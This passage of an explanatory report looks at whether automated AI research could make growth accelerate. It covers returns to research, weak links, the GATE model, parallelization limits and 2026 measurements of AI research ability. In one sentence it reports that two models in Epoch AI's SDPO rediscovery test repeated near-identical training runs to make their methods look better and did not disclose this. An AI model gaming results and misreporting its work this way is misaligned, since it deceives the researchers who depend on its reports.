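| General r = 0 | 14% | 17% | 20% | 100% |
| General r = 1.08 | 11% | 17% | 20% | 100% |

The thresholds here depend little on the economy-wide estimate, which economists have debated most. If general research had no effect, the threshold for every sector would rise by one percentage point. If the estimate were Ekerdt and Wu's 1.08, more than three times the usual value, every threshold would fall by two points.

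The chip estimate has the largest effect on the result. Lowering it from 5 to 1 more than doubles the threshold for every sector and makes the other estimates matter more. With a chip r of 1, raising the general r from 0.32 to 1.08 lowers the threshold from 28% to 21%.

The low thresholds therefore depend on whether an r based on transistor counts also describes how much useful computation a dollar buys. With an r of 2.5, as in the earlier square-root example, AI has to do 20% of all tasks instead of 13%.

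The software estimate matters most when AI works mainly in software research. In the simulation with full software automation and 5% elsewhere, the other sectors contribute 0.33, so growth accelerates if software's r is above 0.67. If the r for chips were 1, that threshold would rise to 0.87. Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI estimate of 0.95 is above both thresholds, while the low end of Tadepalli's interval, 0.45, is below them.

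Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, an earlier account without equations, puts the chance that better chip technology alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 65%. That is lower than the r of 5 suggests, because at that value full automation of chip research would reach five times the threshold. Forethought puts the chance at about 50% for software alone, which fits an r close to 1, and at about 80% for producing more chips.

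### Tasks left to people

At the 13% threshold, growth explodes while people still do 87% of the tasks in every sector. This can happen because the condition assumes that 1% more AI labour raises a sector's labour input by f%, however much AI labour there already is. With f at 0.13, a million times as much AI labour would make research effort six times as large, and further increases would keep adding to it.

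The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one task can make up for another. The condition with a fixed f corresponds to a σ of 1. If σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the others. In the extreme case σ is 0, as in a research project with ten equally long steps that must be done in order. If AI does nine of them instantly, the project takes a tenth of the time, and improving AI at those nine steps can't shorten it further.

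With a σ of 0.3, unlimited AI labour on 13% of equally important research tasks would raise total research effort by at most 22%, even if all the researchers moved to the remaining tasks, so the feedback would soon stop.

The effect of 1% more AI labour in a sector depends on AI's share of labour costs there, not on its share of tasks. When tasks are complements and AI does a fixed set of them, its share of labour costs falls as AI labour becomes abundant. A sector could therefore start above the threshold and later drop below it, even if AI continues to do all the same tasks.

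Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. The standard model of tasks gives an idea of how fast that is. Once AI labour is so abundant that only human tasks hold research back, the growth of research effort is:

growth of effort = growth in the number of researchers + x / (1 − σ)

Here x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that AI takes over each year. Effort rises because researchers concentrate on fewer tasks. With σ at 0.3 and x at 10%, this adds about 14% a year. If x stays at 10%, the contribution to growth stays constant too, so for growth to keep accelerating, AI has to take over the remaining tasks at an increasing rate.

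That could happen if more AI labour, or the progress behind it, also let AI do more kinds of tasks. With σ at 0.3 and the original values of r, growth would explode if each doubling of AI labour let AI take over more than about 6% of the remaining human tasks in every sector. If only software research were automated and its r were 1.2, the threshold would be about 33%.

This process would also have to continue until almost no human tasks were left. If AI could never do 3% of research tasks, a fixed number of researchers concentrating on those tasks could raise effort at most about 150-fold. A permanent bottleneck can therefore rule out a singularity but still allow very large gains.

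### Estimates of weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use the term "weak links" for essential tasks that limit total output. They set σ at 0.3, based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. A review of this literature argues for an average of 0.3, though two recent papers estimate 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. In Jones and Tonetti's model, these figures are upper limits on σ, because they also reflect firms' ability to switch tasks from people to machines.

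The history of computers also suggests that tasks are complements. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers and related technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Businesses used far more computing, but its price fell so much that they spent a smaller share of their income on it.

With a σ of 0.3, even unlimited productivity in some tasks raises output only modestly. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that making its tasks infinitely productive would raise output by less than 2%. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of output, would raise output by 18%.

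These calculations assume that nothing else changes, so the people who did the cognitive work don't take other jobs. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and were as productive as the people already there, the same equation would give a gain of about 48%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what displaced workers do, though even with the larger gain the economy would be far from explosive growth.

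#### Forecasts with weak links

Jones and Tonetti then let automation develop over time. In their model, the economy spends part of its output on research, new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both research and production. They take the returns to research from Bloom and colleagues, with a λ of 1 and a β of 3, so r is one third.

In one calibration of the model, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in US private business since 1950, where their productivity at a given task grew 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. In the other, they improve as they have in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points.

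| | Based on private business | Based on computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | almost 10% a year by 2040 |
| Income in 2060 | 13% above its previous trend | infinite, unless people must always do some tasks |

Both versions use the same r, so the difference comes from how fast machines improve. Jones and Tonetti multiply r by a measure of how strongly ideas raise output through better machines and workers. If people's share of tasks approaches zero but never reaches it, growth explodes when the product is above 1. The product is 0.95 with the business data and 2.06 with the computer data.

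The business version is so close to the threshold that raising r from 0.33 to 0.36 would cause an explosion if nothing else changed. Jones and Tonetti use this version to compare three futures, in which people eventually do no tasks, a vanishing share of tasks, or a permanent 3% of tasks. The three are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. After that, growth explodes if AI can do every task, but if people keep 3% of tasks, it falls to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their tasks.

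The historical calibration has a serious weakness because it relies on an AI research tool's estimates of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked the tool to list essential tasks and judge what fraction of each was automated in different decades. If automation in private business advanced half as fast as the tool estimated, their minimum estimate of the gap between machine and human progress falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The forecast depends on machines having improved much faster than people, and most of the evidence for that would be gone.

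Jones and Tonetti label the March 2026 version preliminary, and their results have varied between versions. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites an earlier version, with a 4% gain in output by 2040 and a suggestion that any explosion might not show up in the data until after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (July 2026) cites growth of 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario, up from almost 10% in the March version.

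Coey attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to their views on weak links. Bayesian Investor expects AI to automate work earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can accelerate only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. A better estimate of r would not settle this disagreement, because r measures how much research effort raises technology, not which tasks a better technology can perform.

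### When investment and automation respond to progress

Davidson and colleagues' condition takes the automated fraction of tasks as given and assumes that the economy spends a constant share of output on chips. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) instead describes a model in which both respond to progress in AI. An imaginary planner divides output each year between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, chip research and software research to make people as well off as possible over time. The planner also decides how to split computing power between training AI and running it.

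More training lets AI do more kinds of tasks. Each tenfold increase in effective computing power automates the same additional share of tasks, from a starting level of computing power up to the level needed for full automation. Effective computing power counts software improvements as well as hardware. Investment therefore speeds up automation, which raises the output available for further investment.

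*GATE*'s default returns for chips are much lower than those in Davidson and colleagues' model. It sets λ at 0.14 and β at 0.0769, which gives an r of about 1.8 instead of 5. In Davidson and colleagues' condition, an r of 1.8 would raise the threshold from 13% to 23% for every sector and from 20% to 55% for chips alone. Because λ is low, doubling spending on chip research speeds up progress by only 10%, so extra money takes a long time to have its full effect.

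Chip efficiency also has a ceiling, by default 100,000 times its starting level. The growth rate shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance to the ceiling, measured in factors of ten, so it halves after a gain of about 316-fold, even without the effect of β. The ceiling therefore makes ideas harder to find from the beginning. With β and the ceiling combined, r is about 0.85 at the start and 0.56 halfway to the ceiling. A forecast can thus start from historical returns above 1 and still have returns below 1 in practice.

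Other features slow the expansion of computing power. The cost of adding chips rises steeply when the planner adds many at once, and chips lose about 30% of their value each year. Computers can also release only a limited amount of heat without harming the environment.

Complementarity between tasks limits output less in *GATE* than in Jones and Tonetti's model, because *GATE*'s default elasticity of substitution is about 0.6, twice theirs. With 0.6 in Jones and Tonetti's formula, infinitely productive cognitive work would raise output by about 87% instead of 18%. Users can choose elasticities from about 0.17 to 0.83, which covers very strong to fairly weak bottlenecks. They can also choose whether displaced workers move freely to other tasks or leave the workforce, but not an intermediate case.

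The planner considers all the benefits of research, including those a private company couldn't profit from, and knows in advance how automation will progress. Both assumptions tend to make investment higher than it would be in a real market. Optional settings lower the planner's estimate of the returns to research or make the future course of automation uncertain.

In *GATE*, however, AI does not improve technology outside chips and software, so general research contributes nothing to growth. Epoch AI acknowledges that this may make the forecasts too conservative. It kept other technology fixed partly because including its feedback would often produce hyperbolic growth and unlimited future consumption, which the planner's calculation can't easily handle. The lack of a singularity in *GATE* therefore results partly from this assumption. As chips and software approach their ceilings, growth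 comes to depend on building more machines, and it levels off after full automation.

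## Whether parameters measured on human researchers hold for AI researchers

Nearly every estimate of λ, β and r is based on research done by people, but models of automated research apply these estimates to AI systems. Davidson and colleagues explicitly assume that the parameters are properties of discovery in general, not just of discovery by humans.

Applying these estimates to AI researchers is reasonable if ideas get harder to find because researchers have already taken the easy ones, since a machine would then face the same difficulty as a person. But the estimates also depend on how people work. Human researchers need long training, differ in ability, and can keep track of only a few colleagues' results. AI researchers may differ on each point, which could raise or lower r.

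### How much research can happen at once

In the idea production function, enough effort can produce any speed of progress. With a λ of 0.2, the average in Sequeira and Neves's review, making progress 100 times faster takes 10 billion times as much effort.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that at any given time there is a ceiling on how much adding researchers can speed up research. He imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many of those tests at the same time. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. The term covers anything that helps researchers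 divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results, such as the agent teams that Anthropic developed so that many AI agents can work on one project.

In his model, effective research effort equals whichever is scarcer, the research inputs themselves or the technology for using them in parallel. In the notation used here, this can be written as:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · (the smaller of I and P)^λ

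P is the largest research effort that can be used at once with current tools. The standard equation applies as long as research effort, I, is below P. Above P, more effort adds nothing until the tools improve.

AI research has two bottlenecks of this kind. One is that experiments take time and often depend on earlier experiments. If a project needs five training runs in sequence and each takes 20 days, it takes at least 100 days even with unlimited chips, though faster chips would shorten it. A company also can't skip the sequence by trying everything at once. Trammell considers a model with 10 trillion parameters, each of which can take only two values. Storing every possible version would require a structure so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

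The other bottleneck is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating each other's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they produce.

#### Three cases

The effect on growth depends on how fast P rises as technology improves. Suppose AI does all the research on fixed hardware and r is above 1, so the standard model predicts an explosion. Trammell describes three possible outcomes. If P rises at least as fast as research effort, growth explodes as the standard model predicts. If P rises more slowly than effort but faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, growth still explodes but takes longer. If P rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

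The earlier software example, with λ at 1, r at 1.25 and starting growth of 10% a year, gives an idea of the sizes. At that r, each 1% improvement in A means that researchers need 0.8% more effort to maintain the same growth rate. The table assumes that P limits research from the start:

| Rise in P when A improves by 1% | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Years until A becomes infinite |
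|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 13% shorter | 50 |
| 0.9% | 7% shorter | 100 |
| 0.8% | the same | never |
| 0.5% | 23% longer | never |

A small shortfall in coordination tools therefore doubles the time until the explosion, and a slightly larger one prevents it, even though λ, β and r are the same in every row.

#### Why past growth does not reveal the limit

Trammell thinks research inputs have usually been scarcer than the means of using them in parallel. If so, past data show only that P was at least as large as I. A field with 1,000 researchers would have progressed at the same rate whether its tools could support 5,000 people or 5 million. The difference would appear only once AI multiplied the number of researchers.

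The historical estimates can still rule out accelerating self-improvement on fixed hardware, because it doesn't occur in Trammell's model either if r for software is below 1. If r is above 1, whether self-improvement accelerates depends on a quantity that hardly anyone has studied. His argument can therefore only weaken the case for a software explosion based on past growth rates. It applies to research, not production, so an economy could still grow very fast by building more machines.

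### Copies compared with colleagues

AI researchers may also be easier to coordinate than people. Trammell points out that new copies can start with identical knowledge and context, without years of education or onboarding, and can share code and experiment logs. He expects that replacing people with machines could raise P in one large jump.

Such a jump postpones the limit without removing it. Suppose P rises a thousandfold and then stays constant, while the number of AI researchers doubles every month. The researchers would use up the extra capacity in about ten months.

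Better judgement about which ideas to pursue, often called research taste, could speed up progress without adding researchers. Trammell notes that AI systems might improve at this much faster than people can. AI systems also presumably won't leave to found competing companies, and some growth models suggest that the absence of such departures would speed up technological development a great deal. Neither effect appears in an r estimated from human research, where individual ability changes slowly and people can resign.

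#### Quality and training

Copying also avoids the decline in average ability that can come with hiring more people. Ekerdt and Wu's correction for that decline raises r from 0.58 to 1.08. Since the thousandth copy of an AI system is as able as the first, the corrected figure suits AI researchers better. It isn't clear how large the correction should be for estimates based on AI companies. Their rapid hiring may have brought in weaker researchers, but rising pay may have attracted stronger ones.

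The difficulty of finding ideas, β, may partly reflect human limits too. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones describes the "burden of knowledge": as humanity learns more, each researcher can know a smaller share of the total and has to specialise more narrowly. An AI system can draw on many fields at once, and every copy of a trained system has the same knowledge.

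If part of the measured β comes from this burden, AI researchers would have a lower β and a higher r. For example, if it accounted for a third of the US economy's β of 3.1, removing it would raise r from 0.32 to 0.48. Nobody has measured the fraction. It is probably smaller in machine learning, where much of the important knowledge is recent, than in medicine or physics. The correction may therefore matter least for the software estimates, where r is close to the threshold of 1.

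#### Correlated errors

Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, so copies of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could be limited in the same way even if each were as smart as Einstein.

A standard formula from statistics shows how quickly correlation reduces the value of extra copies. If N researchers each estimate how promising an idea is, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, their average is as accurate as that of:

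N / (1 + (N − 1) · ρ)

independent researchers. With ρ at 0.1, ten copies are worth about five independent judges, a hundred are worth about nine, and no number of copies is worth more than ten. In work of this kind, λ would fall towards zero as the number of copies grew. The formula doesn't apply to tasks that copies can simply divide between them, such as writing separate parts of a program.

Developers may be able to reduce the correlation. Trammell says current AI systems are much less diverse than an equal number of people, but he expects developers could eventually make them more diverse, because artificial networks are far easier to alter than brains. λ for AI researchers would then depend partly on how much developers invest in making the copies different from one another.

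### Whether research labour can replace experiments

Estimates of r for AI companies come from years when staff and computing power grew together. If AI systems take over the research on fixed hardware, only labour will grow, and the outcome will depend on whether better planning and analysis can make up for a shortage of experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution, σ, between staff and computing power. They assumed that companies choose the cheapest combination of the two. Under this assumption, σ is high if companies buy much more computing power per employee when it becomes cheaper relative to wages, and low if the mix hardly responds to prices. The data run to 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek.

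The answer depended on how they measured computing:

| Measure of computing | Estimated σ | Standard error, including doubts about the data |
|---|---|---|
| Total research computing | 2.58 | 0.68 |
| Number of experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | 0.30 |

Computing and labour replace each other easily under the first measure but hardly at all under the second. The second estimate of σ is negative, which is impossible in the model, but it is well within the margin of error of zero. The results differ because the cost of a single calculation fell while the largest models grew so much that an experiment at the frontier became more expensive.

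To see how much this matters, suppose research labour rises a thousandfold with fixed computing power, and labour initially accounts for a third of research costs. The standard equation for a constant σ then gives these increases in research effort:

| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 170-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.5-fold |
| 0 | none |

A σ of 0.5 is at the upper end of the range for frontier experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, any σ below 1 rules out a software explosion on fixed hardware unless ideas get easier to find as technology advances. A value of r measured while computing power was growing would then be of little use for predicting what AI researchers could do if computing power stayed fixed.

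Whitfill and Wu prefer the version based on frontier experiments because adding the size of companies' training runs to the regression changes the result, which shouldn't happen if total computing is the right measure. They conclude that a shortage of computing could seriously hold back an intelligence explosion, though they don't put much weight on the estimate.

That caution is justified because the data are limited. Companies rarely disclose how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took OpenAI's reported ratio of research to training costs in 2024 and applied it to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed, which is one of the things the second version is supposed to measure. The prices are also doubtful, because AI companies get some of their computing through partnerships with investors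 instead of buying it on the open market.

Even a reliable estimate of σ for 2014 to 2024 might not hold for AI researchers. They could learn to predict the results of large experiments from small ones better than people do, which would let the same hardware support more useful tests. They would still have to test methods at full size eventually.

### Agents exhaust different improvements

The usual β describes how quickly people use up the improvements they can find, but AI agents may be able to find different ones. The economist Tom Cunningham compares research to picking apples, in which agents quickly take the fruit they can reach and then make little progress until a stronger model arrives. In his reading of the evidence up to March 2026, agents could advance a well-studied optimisation problem by about as much as a month of professional work before they got stuck. One agent might match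 one person for that month, but a second agent wouldn't add as much as a second person would.

Work on small language models fits this description. In early 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a training program over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by about 11%. Karpathy had missed these changes when tuning the program by hand, but he did not consider them groundbreaking.

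The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, allows ideas from AI systems to be compared with ideas from people. Contestants have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes since May 2024. Muon, a new optimiser developed by people, cut it by 21% in one step. Two of the contributions from AI systems cut it by about 1% each. These two came late in the competition, when improvements were harder to find, so the difference in time saved doesn't only reflect ability. AI models have also improved a great deal since.

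If agents and people exhaust different sets of improvements, there is no single β. An agent would appear very productive on a problem that only people had worked on and unproductive on one that other agents had already optimised. Measuring its returns on the first kind of problem would overestimate what further agents could add. Each new generation of models could bring another burst of progress, so the long-run returns would depend on how many new improvements each generation could find, which cannot be estimated from human data.

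### From a few per cent a year to a thousandfold

Models of automated research also apply the parameters to much larger changes in effort than any in the data. US research effort grew by 4.3% a year after the 1930s. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take about 164 years. If effort grew 2.4-fold a year, Tadepalli's figure for staff growth at leading AI companies, it would take about eight years. In a model of self-improving software, it could happen within months.

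A small error in λ produces a large error in predicted progress over such a range. The Stockfish estimate of 0.39 has a standard error of 0.08. For a 23% increase in effort, the project's typical annual growth, values of λ within two standard errors imply that progress speeds up by 5% to 12%. For a thousandfold increase, they imply that it speeds up 5-fold to 45-fold.

The shape of the relationship matters even more. With a constant λ of 0.39, progress keeps speeding up as effort rises. Suppose instead that returns level off, with progress proportional to I / (I + 0.64), where today's effort is 1. The two curves are almost identical near today's level:

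| Increase in effort | Faster progress with a constant λ | Faster progress if returns level off |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| 10-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 15-fold | 1.6-fold |

No existing dataset could distinguish an 8.4% increase from a 7.9% one, so the choice between the two curves is a matter of judgement. Using the usual equation means choosing the curve in which λ is constant.

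λ could also depend on how quickly research effort increases. When effort grows over decades, researchers have time to found new journals, divide into specialities and build better instruments. Historical estimates of λ include the benefits of those adjustments, so they could be too high for a sudden jump. AI agents might reorganise in days instead of decades, but their number would also grow much faster.

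### Direct measurements in 2026

By 2026, researchers could observe AI systems doing parts of AI research, so they no longer had to rely only on comparisons with people. In Benjamin Jones's model, AI's effect on research depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at those tasks, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back research overall. Most of the new measurements concern only AI's share of tasks or its productivity at them.

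#### Rediscovering a human method

Epoch AI tested whether AI could carry out a whole research project by asking two models to invent a technique that improved on a strong existing method. The test was based on SDPO, a recent human-invented training technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

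GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. Its method slowed down training, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) puts the figure at 15% after correcting for this. The full report of the same title (Owen, 2026) puts Claude Fable 5 at only 2%. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better, and neither reported this properly.

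Two newer models didn't fully solve the task either, even though they had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks.

The test measures whether an AI system can match one successful human project at a fixed level of effort. Estimating λ would require repeating the test with different amounts of effort, and estimating β would require starting from more and less advanced methods. The comparison is also demanding, because SDPO was successful enough to publish and many human projects fail.

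*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar weakness in two case studies. Agents did the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results. Most other tests of AI research use narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check, so they can overstate how close agents are to replacing researchers.

#### Completing tasks inside a company

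OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, instead measures agents' performance in everyday work. EconoTimes, in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), gives the main estimates:

| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% completed unaided | 46% completed unaided |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% completed unaided | 35% completed unaided |

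Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

These figures measure how much of the work agents can take over, which is close to the automation share, f, in growth models, but not how much faster research becomes. If a project consisted of equally long tasks in sequence and agents did 46% of them instantly, the project would finish at most 1.9 times as fast. The success rate also depends on what researchers choose to delegate. If they respond to better agents by handing over harder tasks, the rate can stay flat while the agents improve.

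OpenAI doesn't treat such figures as a measure of overall progress. In an earlier report in the same series, from September, it wrote that research has many potential bottlenecks, so the overall pace of research probably wouldn't keep up with measures of agent use. People still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

The research organisation METR measured the effect of a better model more directly in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by randomly giving participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

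Random assignment makes this good evidence that the newer model caused the difference on this task. The result measures one half of the feedback loop, how much a better model increases research effort. It does not measure how much that extra effort improves the next model, which depends on r. The result also comes from a small pilot on a single optimisation problem, the kind of work agents do best.

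#### Progress in the models themselves

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published figures on the output of AI research in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Kaplan writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

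This matters for r because outside researchers use such estimates to calculate efficiency. Suppose they believe efficiency tripled in a year, but the newer model used half the computing they assumed. Efficiency would then have risen sixfold, and with staff growing 2.4-fold, the simple ratio of growth rates would be about 2.0 instead of 1.3. If they had also overestimated the computing of older models by the same factor, the ratio wouldn't change.

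Kaplan also published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The record leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A full measure of A would have to include both stages.

Even with better data on A, estimating r requires a measure of research effort, which the loss record does not contain. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If so, effort has grown faster than the number of staff, which would lower the estimate of r and offset some of the increase from the correction to efficiency.

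More of the missing data may become public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report the share of their research that AI performs and how they divide their computing power between uses. A few years of such figures and a consistent measure of efficiency would allow a proper estimate. But companies have reasons to withhold the most useful details. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations.

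### An experiment on AI researchers

Unlike growth economists, AI researchers can vary research effort deliberately. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT train more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Every group would start from the same program, so the experiment could separate the effect of having more agents work at once from the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

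Suppose 10 agents make the program 4% more efficient in a week, and 100 agents make it 8% more efficient. Ten times the effort has doubled progress, which gives a λ of 0.3. If 1,000 agents also achieve only 8%, they have reached the limit (P). Trammell suggests repeating the test with better coordination tools to see how far the limit moves.

Researchers could extend the same setup to measure β. If 100 agents make the original program 8% more efficient in a week, but gain only 4% when they start from a version that is already twice as efficient, β is 1. With λ at 0.3, r would then be 0.3.

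The experiment measures returns to labour alone if the groups share a fixed amount of computing power, and returns to labour and computing power together if each agent is given its own chips. The choice of starting program would also affect the result, since agents will make faster progress on one that other agents haven't already optimised.

NanoGPT also trains in minutes, while the largest models take weeks or months, so the experiment would largely miss the delays caused by long training runs. An estimate from current agents may not hold for later systems that can choose their own research questions. Repeating the experiment with each new generation of models would show whether λ and β stay constant as AI researchers improve.

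The technical paper behind Trammell's essay suggests another approach that needs no new experiments. Researchers could study past improvements to NanoGPT to find out which worked independently and which depended on others. Many agents could have found the independent ones at the same time, while the dependent ones probably had to come in sequence.
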